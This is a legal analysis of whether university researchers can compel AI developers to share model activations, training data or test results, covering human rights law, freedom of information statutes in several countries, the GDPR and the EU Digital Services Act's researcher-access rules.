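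A supporter of researcher access could use that reason to argue the opposite. No freedom of information request to a public fund will produce a private developer's activations, so secrecy here does close off the subject, and the state should provide some mechanism for access. The argument has some force, but the earlier disputes involved willing speakers. The actor wanted to talk, and the broadcasters wanted the Iraqi family to watch. In both disputes a private party stood between speaker and listener, a situation *Leander* already covered. The same reasoning may protect an engineer who leaks evidence of danger to outsiders, but it does not help a researcher whose only possible source is a company that refuses to share.

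*Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003) is closer, because the owner was unwilling. Campaigners wanted to collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre that served as the town centre of Washington, in north-east England. They lost because they could still campaign elsewhere. But the Court left open that a state might have to intervene if a private owner's control prevented any effective exercise of freedom of expression, giving the example of a town run entirely by a private body.

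Researchers could compare a closed model to the privately controlled town described in *Appleby*, because there is nowhere else to study its activations. But they can still question the model through an ordinary account, study open-weight models and publish whatever they find. The company's refusal therefore seems to fall short of the *Appleby* test, which requires that the right be destroyed, because it makes their work worse without preventing it. The campaigners in *Appleby* also wanted to use a space already open to shoppers, whereas the researchers want access to model internals that have never been open to the public.

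Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life, has produced a firmer duty. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), people who lived near a chemical factory complained that nobody had told them about the risk of an accident. The Court rejected their claim under Article 10 but found a violation of Article 8, because the authorities had left them waiting for information they needed to judge the danger to their families. This is the closest the case law comes to a right to know about industrial hazards, and it fits arguments about dangerous AI rather well. But the right belonged to the people at risk, and the duty to inform them fell on the state. The university group has no special exposure to the model, and the dataset it wants for an experiment is very different from a warning to residents.

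Predictions about how far the Court will go depend partly on how one reads its history. Hins and Voorhoof (2007), in *Access to State Held Information as a Fundamental Right*, argued that Article 10 already implied a duty to give access to official documents, at a time when the Court was reluctant to say so. They predicted that the Court would soon change its position, and nine years later it largely did. A supporter of a broader right might expect the Court to extend this duty next to private holders of important information.

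A sceptic can point out that the Court was persuaded in 2016 by the freedom of information laws in nearly all of the 31 European states it surveyed, and by an existing treaty on access to official documents. There is no similar agreement about documents in private hands, and few statutes cover them. The Court also tends to defer to national courts that have weighed free speech against business secrets, as it did in *Boronyák*. The sceptic's argument would weaken if more European countries passed laws opening company data to researchers, but researchers could then use those laws directly.

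### Companies that perform public functions

The group could instead argue that an AI developer is a public authority for these purposes. The Court looks beyond legal form. In *Zöldi v. Hungary* (2024), a journalist asked two foundations who had received their grants. The foundations had separate legal personality, but Hungary's national bank had set them up with public money, and the Hungarian Constitutional Court had found that they performed a public task. The Strasbourg court held that they could count as public authorities and that the refusal to tell the journalist violated Article 10.

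Hardly any of this describes a leading AI company. Private investors founded and finance these firms, and no legislature has given them a task. Nobody treats supermarkets or banks as authorities just because they are indispensable, which weakens the argument supporters sometimes make that AI has become a public function because so many people depend on it. In *Zöldi* the Court relied on the foundations' origins and the source of their money, as well as on what they did.

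The argument works better for particular uses of a model. If a welfare agency uses a commercial model to decide who receives benefits, the company is helping to perform a state function, and records about that use are plausibly public information. Bloch-Wehba's *Access to Algorithms* (2020) similarly argues that in American law, open records statutes and the First Amendment both support access to automated systems that governments buy from private suppliers. A researcher who wanted the agency's test results could rely on this argument. But the university group wants to study the general model, which the company trained for all its customers, and one government contract would not make all of that training public business.

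*Zöldi* also shows that winning may achieve little. The journalist made her request in February 2015 and won in April 2024, receiving €1,000 in damages and €3,600 for costs. The Court accepted that the information she sought might have lost all relevance after four years, and a frontier model would probably be obsolete sooner.

### The right to science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and commits states to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. It seems at first to suit the group better than Article 10, because it mentions research directly and does not mention interference by public authority.

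The UN committee that oversees the treaty interpreted it in General Comment 25 (2020) as requiring states to stop private parties from interfering with the right, for instance by preventing access to knowledge. The committee also said states should impose a duty of human rights due diligence on companies, particularly big technology companies. A company could answer that the same article protects the material interests of authors, but an earlier general comment reserves that protection for human beings.

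Supporters can fairly use these texts to argue that a government should legislate, but the texts are a much weaker basis for a legal claim. The committee's comments are influential interpretations but not binding, and "access to knowledge" more naturally means published science and its applications than one firm's unpublished measurements. States also have wide discretion over how they fulfil the treaty's rights. There is little case law. In *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (2019), a couple complained, among other things, that Italian law kept them from donating embryos to research. The committee found that part inadmissible and decided the case on the right to health. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it.

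### Broader rights in the Americas, at the UN and in Africa

Other international bodies recognize a broader right to information than Strasbourg does, which raises the question of whether that right extends to companies. *Claude Reyes et al. v. Chile* (2006) is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on the right. Marcel Claude Reyes, who ran an environmental foundation, asked Chile's foreign investment committee about a large logging project, including what the committee had done to check the investors. The committee released some of the information and withheld the rest without giving reasons.

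The American Convention does protect a freedom to "seek" information, and the Inter-American Court held that it gives everyone a right to information held by the state. Applicants do not have to show a personal interest, and the state must justify any refusal. Under that rule the university group would not need to prove that it was a watchdog or that its experiment depended on the data. The request concerned a private company's project, but the right applied to the state committee that held the file. Claude Reyes did not ask the court for a right to search the investors' own records, and the court did not grant one. The United States has not ratified this convention either.

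In General Comment 34 (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee interprets freedom of expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as including a right of access to records held by public bodies, whatever the records' source or form. The committee adds that other entities may count as public bodies when they carry out public functions, a position close to that in *Zöldi*. States must also protect people against private acts that impair freedom of expression, but the committee does not derive from this a right to a company's files. The United States ratified the treaty but declared at the time that American courts could not apply the relevant articles directly.

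The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has gone furthest. Its 2019 Declaration of Principles recognises a right to information held by private bodies where it may assist in exercising or protecting any right. The wording follows a South African statute. Under this approach, a claim against a private company depends on whether the group needs the activations to exercise a right, such as freedom of expression or academic freedom. The declaration is not binding, and none of the leading frontier developers is based in Africa.

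### The First Amendment

Since most of the companies are American, the United States Constitution matters more in practice than any of these treaties, but it is also the least helpful. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a California broadcaster wanted to inspect and film part of a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself. The Supreme Court ruled against the broadcaster 4 to 3. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the First Amendment creates no right of access to government information or sources of information under government control. Only two other justices joined his opinion, but the Court has since treated the point as settled. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), it held unanimously that there is no constitutional right to obtain all the information that freedom of information laws provide.

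*Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980) made an exception. After a judge closed a murder trial to the public, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment guarantees the public's right to attend criminal trials. Later decisions turned this into a two-part test of whether a type of proceeding has historically been open and whether openness helps it function. The reasoning in the second part resembles the Strasbourg view that access can be instrumental to free speech. Courts have seldom extended the test far beyond the courtroom, and in 2002 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it covers even deportation hearings. The group would fail the historical part because companies have never opened their training runs to the public.

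The First Amendment restrains only the government. A private body falls under it when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, and the Supreme Court applies that condition strictly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held by 5 votes to 4 that a non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels did not qualify. A company that sells access to a language model has a weaker link to government, so it certainly would not qualify either. A company might even use the First Amendment to challenge a law that forced it to disclose information.

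### What the doctrine can still do

Writers who want outsiders to have access to AI systems have tended to ask legislators for it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls for broader access for approved researchers and notes that the EU's AI Act has no access provision comparable to the one in the Digital Services Act. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) recommends legislation as a backstop for important projects that a model's owner would rather decline. These proposals would be less necessary if courts could already order access under human rights law.

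The watchdog cases could matter a great deal once a legislature passes a disclosure law. A company subject to such a law in Europe would probably complain that the law violates its property rights and business secrets. The government could reply that the law also serves researchers' Convention right to inform the public, and the Court would have to weigh that right against the company's. If the law set up an approval process and an official refused the university group without proper reasons, the group could bring a much more conventional Article 10 case, because the refusal would come from a public authority.

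## What can freedom of information laws obtain?

Under an ordinary freedom of information law, the university group would have to prove much less than in Strasbourg. *Access to Information as a Human Right and Constitutional Guarantee* (Riegner, 2017) describes the usual design, in which a public authority may refuse a request only on grounds listed in the statute, and an independent body can review the refusal. More than 100 countries had such a law by 2017. Most of these laws cover only the state, so the group would have to ask a government for whatever it holds on the model. A few, mostly in Africa, also give access to the records of private companies.

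### What governments hold

The public bodies that test or regulate frontier models are the most likely to hold relevant records. In the United States, that is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

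NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in 2024 that CAISI's predecessor would receive access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using versions trained only to be helpful, and could read the chain-of-thought of OpenAI's safety monitor. Customers get neither kind of access, but a company can give both to an institute while keeping the model on its own servers. Neither institute has announced that it holds the weights of a closed frontier model or a stored set of its activations. Such a test would normally leave the government with prompts, answers, scores and a report.

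Even that much depends on the companies' cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, although by 1 December the institute was publishing results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the EU AI Office's talks with Anthropic had not given it access to the Mythos model. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what they could request. When asked which companies had given the UK institute early access, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

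### The American Act

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, gives any person a right to the records of federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. An agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, and dissatisfied requesters can sue.

The agency must have the record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The Supreme Court ruled against them because private researchers held the data, even though the funding agency had a right to obtain it. By the same reasoning, if a contract lets CAISI inspect a model's internals, those internals do not become agency records until CAISI takes a copy.

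FOIA also does not require an agency to create records. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that searching an existing database does not count as creating a record, which helps people who want statistics. Running a model 10,000 more times would be hard to describe as searching an existing database.

If a company has given material to the government, the main obstacle to obtaining it is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. Courts used to ask whether release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended that test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's food stamp revenue. The Supreme Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it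 private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

An AI company could show that it keeps its honesty data private just by pointing out that it has never published any. The government may also have given an assurance of confidentiality. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that the president's June 2026 order on advanced AI directs agencies to apply confidentiality and intellectual property protections to models under government review.

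The group could cite a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which forbids an agency to withhold a record unless it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about drug trial records, a federal appeals court took this to mean harm to the company's commercial interests, which partly restores the old test. But the government won that case by explaining how competitors could use the records, and an AI company could say much the same about its training data.

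The better reply is that Exemption 4 covers only what the government obtained from someone else. In *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), a court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans because it had generated those details itself. By that reasoning, scores that CAISI calculated in its own tests, or activations it recorded, might count as government information. But courts protect the parts of an agency's document that would reveal what a company supplied in confidence, and the company would surely argue that activations would reveal such information.

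### A refusal in 2026

Actual requests have been for much less sensitive material. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked four agencies for the text of the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry share software vulnerabilities.

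*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement to the court, describes how the agencies responded in the first weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it had too few staff to meet the 20-day limit. The White House science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment. The other two agencies had not acknowledged the letter when the organisation sued on 1 September.

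In mid-September Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the agencies found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and on 30 October withheld every page:

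- The framework itself, at seven pages, fell under the exemptions for national security, for secrecy required by another statute, and for internal deliberation and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft executive order, which the government identified as the record of its legal authority, fell under the exemption for deliberation and legal advice.
- The other 28 records were mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government relied on national security, the other statute and Exemption 4, because it had derived the names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

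The national security claim is questionable because, according to El-Mallawany's declaration, the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The claim about deliberation may also be open to challenge. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* quotes Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, as arguing that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November. But nothing on the government's list contained test results, let alone activations, and the same agencies seem unlikely to release those more readily.

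The government may also be releasing fewer test results. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and notes that the June order creates a classified process for measuring the models' hacking ability. A request for those measurements would face the national security exemption, on which judges tend to defer to the government.

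### European and British requests

EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

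The regulation has helped people who study medicines. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical trial report that the company had written. The EU Court of Justice refused to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole, and the company lost because it had not shown specifically how releasing each part would harm it. The group could argue for the same treatment of a safety report that an AI company files with the AI Office, since the developer also writes that report to satisfy a regulator.

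The AI Act makes that argument harder. Article 91 of the Act (European Union, 2024) lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 78 requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The Court has generally held that sectoral rules of this kind and Regulation 1049/2001 do not automatically override each other, but it has sometimes inferred from such rules that a whole category of files is presumptively confidential. Nobody has yet tested which approach applies to the AI Office's files on models.

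A request for the activations would fail because it would require the institution to create a new document. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court held that an institution need not do this, although it must provide what its ordinary search tools can extract from a database.

So far, European requesters have mostly sought evidence of lobbying. Da Silva asked the Commission's digital department for minutes of its meetings with OpenAI and their correspondence (*Exchanges with OpenAI*), and asked the competition department for similar papers (*Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*). The request site, AsktheEU, lists both requests as partially successful. Veale sought what companies and others had told the Commission about the AI Act (*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*). Another request on the site, to the AI Office, was for a list of the experts who had helped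 to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models.

Delays are common even for routine papers. The European Ombudsman (2024) handled a complaint about a campaign group's April 2023 request for trade officials' documents on the AI Act. The Commission did not reply until August, after the group had complained. It released three of the 14 documents in full and seven with personal data removed, and refused all or part of the other four, citing international relations. It widened access after the Ombudsman asked to inspect the papers, and the inquiry closed in November 2024.

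The UK Freedom of Information Act 2000, as written, is somewhat more favourable to requesters. A department that withholds information to protect commercial interests must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, which Exemption 4 does not require. A separate exemption for information received in confidence does not expressly include this test, but it covers only what the department got from someone else, so it would only partly cover the institute's own findings. A department can also refuse a request on national security grounds.

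British tribunals also take a broader view of what an authority holds. In *Johnson v Information Commissioner* (2007), the tribunal treated an authority as holding information if it had the building blocks and could assemble them without much skill or judgement. If the UK institute held a model's weights, a requester could argue that the weights were the building blocks of the activations. A tribunal would probably reject this argument because running a frontier model takes engineers and expensive hardware, not just the clerical work of assembling figures from files.

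The institute's parent department has a mixed record of disclosing information about AI. In March 2025 it gave *New Scientist* the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state. A month later DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held chatbot records for four other ministers, but withheld them. The response to another request, reported by IT Brief UK, indicated that the government's agreement with OpenAI had led to no trials. Such requests can show whether officials are doing what they announced, which matters to anyone who relies on government testing instead of independent research.

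### How South Africa opens company records

Section 32 of South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to information held by the state, and to information held by "another person" if they need it to exercise or protect any right. Darbishire (2015), in *Ten Challenges for the Right to Information in the Era of Mega-Leaks*, singles the country out for extending the right to private bodies. Under section 50 of the Promotion of Access to Information Act, passed in 2000 to implement the right, a private body must hand over a record if the requester needs it to exercise or protect a right and has followed the procedure, and none of the Act's grounds for refusal applies.

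The Supreme Court of Appeal initially read this narrowly. In *Clutchco v Davis* (2005), a shareholder wanted a family company's accounting records to help him value his shares. The court refused, holding that "required" means reasonably required, which implies a substantial advantage or an element of need. A year later it refused a widow who wanted a hospital's report on its nursing standards before she sued over her husband's death.

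The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, which campaigns in the steel-making region south of Johannesburg, then won a much larger claim. Fourie's *Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance claim court victory* recounts how residents had struggled to find out about pollution from the steelworks. ArcelorMittal South Africa, which made 90% of the country's steel, had an Environmental Master Plan that its predecessor had commissioned between 2000 and 2002. The plan contained specialist tests of soil, water and air around the Vanderbijlpark plant and a 20-year clean-up programme, initially estimated to cost about 1.3 billion rand.

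According to the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa in *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014), the alliance asked the company for the plan and any progress reports in December 2011. Two months later it asked for records about a site at Vereeniging where the company had dumped hazardous waste. The company's lawyers asked how the alliance had learned of the plan's "alleged existence" and why it thought it could take over the regulators' job. The alliance pointed out that the company had cited the plan in its own annual reports. In April 2012 the company refused both requests on the ground that the alliance had not identified a right. The alliance had also asked the regulators, without success.

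The judges rejected the company's argument that the plan was too outdated and scientifically flawed for anyone to need it to monitor pollution today. They reasoned that old measurements provide a baseline for judging newer ones, and that outsiders could check the company's account of the flaws only if they saw the data. They also suspected that the fault lay less in the data than in the consultants' conclusions.

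The company's other main argument was that a general appeal to the constitutional right to a healthy environment was too vague. It helped the alliance that its request had also cited three environmental statutes. One of them calls for public participation in environmental decisions, and the judges thought this principle should extend to companies whose activities affect the environment. They gave weight to the company's acknowledged history of pollution and its published promise to engage with environmental groups, which mentioned the alliance by name. They repeated the warning from *Clutchco* that courts should not force companies to disclose their records over minor irregularities, but they did not consider this claim trivial.

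The court ruled unanimously against the company. Lawyers for Human Rights' *Victory for Vaal communities* (2014) gives 17 December 2014 as the company's deadline for handing over the records, three years and two days after the first request.

### The university group in a South African court

The group would first have to name a right. South Africa's constitution protects academic freedom and freedom of scientific research, which fit the project well but would also fit almost any other. If a wish to do research were enough, any scholar could demand any company's files, and a court mindful of *Clutchco* would look for a way to avoid that result. The alliance could point to residents living beside the pollution and to statutes that provided for public participation, but no South African statute gives the public a comparable role in supervising AI models. The group would have a stronger case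 if it worked with people whom the model had affected, such as applicants whom a bank had turned down because of the model's false statements.

The requester would then have to show that it reasonably requires the records. The finding about baselines helps because AI companies publish summaries of their own honesty tests, much as ArcelorMittal cited its plan to shareholders, and outsiders cannot check those summaries without the underlying data. If a company has publicly promised to work with outside researchers, a judge might also cite that promise against it.

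The Act's definitions and grounds for refusal would affect each kind of material differently. The weights and the company's internal test results are useful comparisons, although the group has not asked for them.

| Material | Does the company hold a record? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the group's prompts | Not until it runs the prompts and saves the numbers | The Act covers recorded information only |
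| Honesty training data | Yes | Commercial harm; privacy of the people who wrote or rated examples |
| Weights | Yes | Commercial harm; a separate ground for computer programs, if weights count as one |
| Internal test results on honesty | Yes | Commercial harm, unless the results would reveal a serious public safety risk |

The exception for safety risks comes from section 68 of the Act, which stops a company from citing commercial harm to withhold product test results when there is such a risk. Section 70 overrides most grounds for refusal if the record would reveal a serious breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety, and if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm. A requester who suspects that a company has found a dangerous fault would have a good argument under either section. The university group is only investigating a hypothesis, so it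 would have trouble meeting the threshold. It might do better to ask first for the internal test results, which already exist and are similar to material that ArcelorMittal had to release.

The Act is also harder to use against a developer based abroad. The judges in the ArcelorMittal case said that companies operating in South Africa, "whether local or international", could not expect secrecy in such circumstances. But the defendant was a South African company with steelworks and documents in the country, even though its parent group is based in Luxembourg. A Californian developer may have only customers or a sales subsidiary in South Africa. The Act applies to records in a body's possession or under its control, and a sales subsidiary does not control the training data or the servers.

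The group could try to sue the parent company directly. A South African court would need to find a sufficient connection with the country, and its order would then have to be enforceable in the United States. American courts routinely enforce foreign judgments for money, but they have no general duty to enforce a foreign order to produce documents. The developer's practical reason to comply would be to keep doing business in South Africa, which may be a weak reason if complying means disclosing its training methods.

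### Other laws that bind companies

Kenya's constitution contains a similar right, and the country's Access to Information Act (2016) applies it to some private bodies, including any company that holds information of significant public interest because it relates to human rights, the environment, or public health and safety. That wording could well cover records about a frontier model's dangers. But the right belongs to Kenyan citizens and entities they control, so the group would need a Kenyan partner, and it would face the same obstacles with a foreign developer. The African Commission's 2019 principles use the looser wording "may assist", which would make the legal test easier to meet in both countries if their courts followed the principles.

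In Europe, the freedom of information laws that cover companies grew out of environmental policy. Under the 1998 Aarhus Convention and the EU directive that implements it, some private firms count as public authorities. The EU Court of Justice held in *Fish Legal* (2013) that these include companies with special legal powers that ordinary firms lack. A British tribunal then applied the ruling to privatised water companies, which have special powers such as compulsory purchase of land, whereas AI developers have none.

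Norway does not impose that condition. Its Environmental Information Act of 2003 lets anyone ask a private business about aspects of its operations that may appreciably affect the environment. A researcher could use it to ask a Norwegian data centre about its electricity and cooling water use, but not to obtain honesty data, which is not environmental information under any plausible reading.

Norway's Transparency Act of 2021 comes closer. Anyone may ask a larger company how it deals with actual and potential harm to human rights, and the Act covers foreign companies that sell in Norway and owe tax there. A company normally has three weeks to reply. The group could ask a developer what it has done about false statements that damage people's rights. But the company would write the explanation itself, and it could generally withhold any underlying data that are trade secrets.

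### An individual's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies directly, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU. Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of the data a company holds about them. If the company has made a significant decision about them wholly by automated means, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

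The EU Court of Justice explained those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, but it disclosed little, citing trade secrets. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be.

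The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies refuse access that would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

People have used Article 15 collectively. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about several drivers, rejecting its trade secrets defence. Researchers could recruit volunteers to make requests and pool the answers, which might be a good way to study a model that screens job applicants.

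Article 15 would not help the university group much, because its prompts are not decisions about anyone. The people who wrote the honesty examples could ask for their own contributions, but the rest of the dataset is not about them. European regulators have also disagreed about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's authority said they do not, while the EU's joint board of regulators said later that year that it depends on the model. The Court suggested explaining how a different input would have changed the result. A company can often do this by running the model twice, so it could satisfy Article 15 without saving any activations.

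## Does the EU's data access right for researchers cover AI models?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, helps researchers study a company's effect on the public, whereas the GDPR helps people find out what a company has done with their own data. Article 40 binds private companies directly, but only those that run a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators mostly had social media in mind, but the list of very large services has included ChatGPT since August 2026.

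Researchers wanted a law because of what happened at Twitter, now X. For years the company let academics collect posts in bulk through a free research interface. It withdrew this access in 2023, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The researchers had no contract or statute to rely on, so they could only pay for commercial access, find another subject or stop. AI evaluators who work inside a developer by invitation are in much the same position today.

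### How a vetted request works

Article 40(4) covers data that a company does not publish. A researcher who wants it must first become a "vetted researcher" for one specific project. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists the conditions. Each applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project
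- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that the data is necessary for the research and proportionate to it
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

Universities clearly count as research organisations. The DSA's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public interest mission. A non-profit evaluator such as METR might therefore qualify, but one that sells tests to AI developers could have trouble showing that it is commercially independent. Applicants can live outside Europe. The policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that the law limits the geographic scope of the research, but not the location of the researcher.

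The research must be about a systemic risk in the EU, or the measures a company takes to reduce one. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the risks that companies must assess under Article 34 include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and users' well-being.

Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the company is established decides. If the applicants meet every condition, that coordinator must approve them and send the company a formal demand for the data, called a reasoned request. The right of access is enforceable, because a company that ignores the request breaks the law and the European Commission can fine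 it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The detailed rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. Researchers have been able to apply since it took effect on 29 October 2025. The DSA and the delegated act together set these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application and send the request | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
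| Ask for the request to be amended | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days from asking |
| Mediate | Both | At most 40 working days |

A company that used every step could delay access to the data for 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. The coordinator can shorten this by declining to mediate, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can also go to court, which would take longer.

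The company can seek an amendment only by arguing that it does not have access to the data, or that providing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. According to the delegated act's recitals, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

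The coordinator sets those conditions and can either have the company send the data to the researchers or require them to work in a secure processing environment, where they analyse the data without taking a copy away. Whoever runs the environment must log what the researchers do and give them enough computing power for the project. The company must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, and it cannot forbid standard analytical tools unless the request allows it to.

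### Public data and the disputes over it

Article 40(12) creates a separate right to data that is publicly accessible on a service, such as posts and their share counts. Researchers ask the company directly, without a coordinator's approval, and do not have to belong to a research organisation. Most disputes so far have been about this right, probably because vetted requests began more than two years later.

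On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. X's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from its pages), and its application process created further obstacles. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes this as the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

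The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) records that AliExpress made binding commitments on researcher access in June 2025, and that the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October. Preliminary findings carry no fine, and the companies can contest them.

Part of the complaint about Meta and TikTok is that their access tools are too restrictive to be useful. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin organisation that studies online debate around elections, told the Commission that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a "clean room", where it audits every script they write and lets them take away only aggregated results. The organisation considers this disproportionate for posts that anyone can read. The objection would be much weaker for model internals, and an AI developer could reasonably ask for a clean room if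 a coordinator ordered it to open its training data.

Democracy Reporting International has also sued X in Germany. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give it public data on the German federal election, but ruled against the organisation in May after hearing X's side. The organisation sued again for data on Hungary's 2026 election, and in February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide it. The second order let researchers enforce the right in their own country, even though X's European base is in Ireland.

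The alternative is to complain to a regulator, which is slow and may not produce any data. The Commission looks for systematic violations and does not rule on individual refusals. In X's case, it published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company 17 months later.

Vetted researchers cannot sue the company directly in the same way, because it has no duty under Article 40(4) until a coordinator sends it a request. If the coordinator refuses, the researchers' dispute is with the coordinator, and they could rely on the Strasbourg case law on public watchdogs.

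### Which AI services are covered

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations this brings, so nobody has yet been able to enforce a vetted request against it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on applications.

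ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. In his summary, updated on 18 October, Peers reports no change to the list after August, so ChatGPT is still the only one. Article 40 therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's Claude, however capable it is and however many businesses use it. The law selects services by their number of EU users, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model might be.

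Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the DSA has no category for large AI services, and that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it now includes a search function. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, more than three times the DSA's threshold.

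It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. By analogy, OpenAI might accept the obligations for search but deny that they apply to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that ordinary chat could still be covered as a related system, because Article 34 makes a company assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems".

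The argument is stronger for the model than for the chat function. When ChatGPT answers from a web search, a language model reads the pages and writes the reply, so the model is part of how the search engine works even on a narrow reading. If the same model also handles ordinary chat, evidence about its internals would be relevant to both. But the argument applies only to models that OpenAI uses in the service. A more powerful model that OpenAI keeps for internal research would be very hard to describe as part of a search engine.

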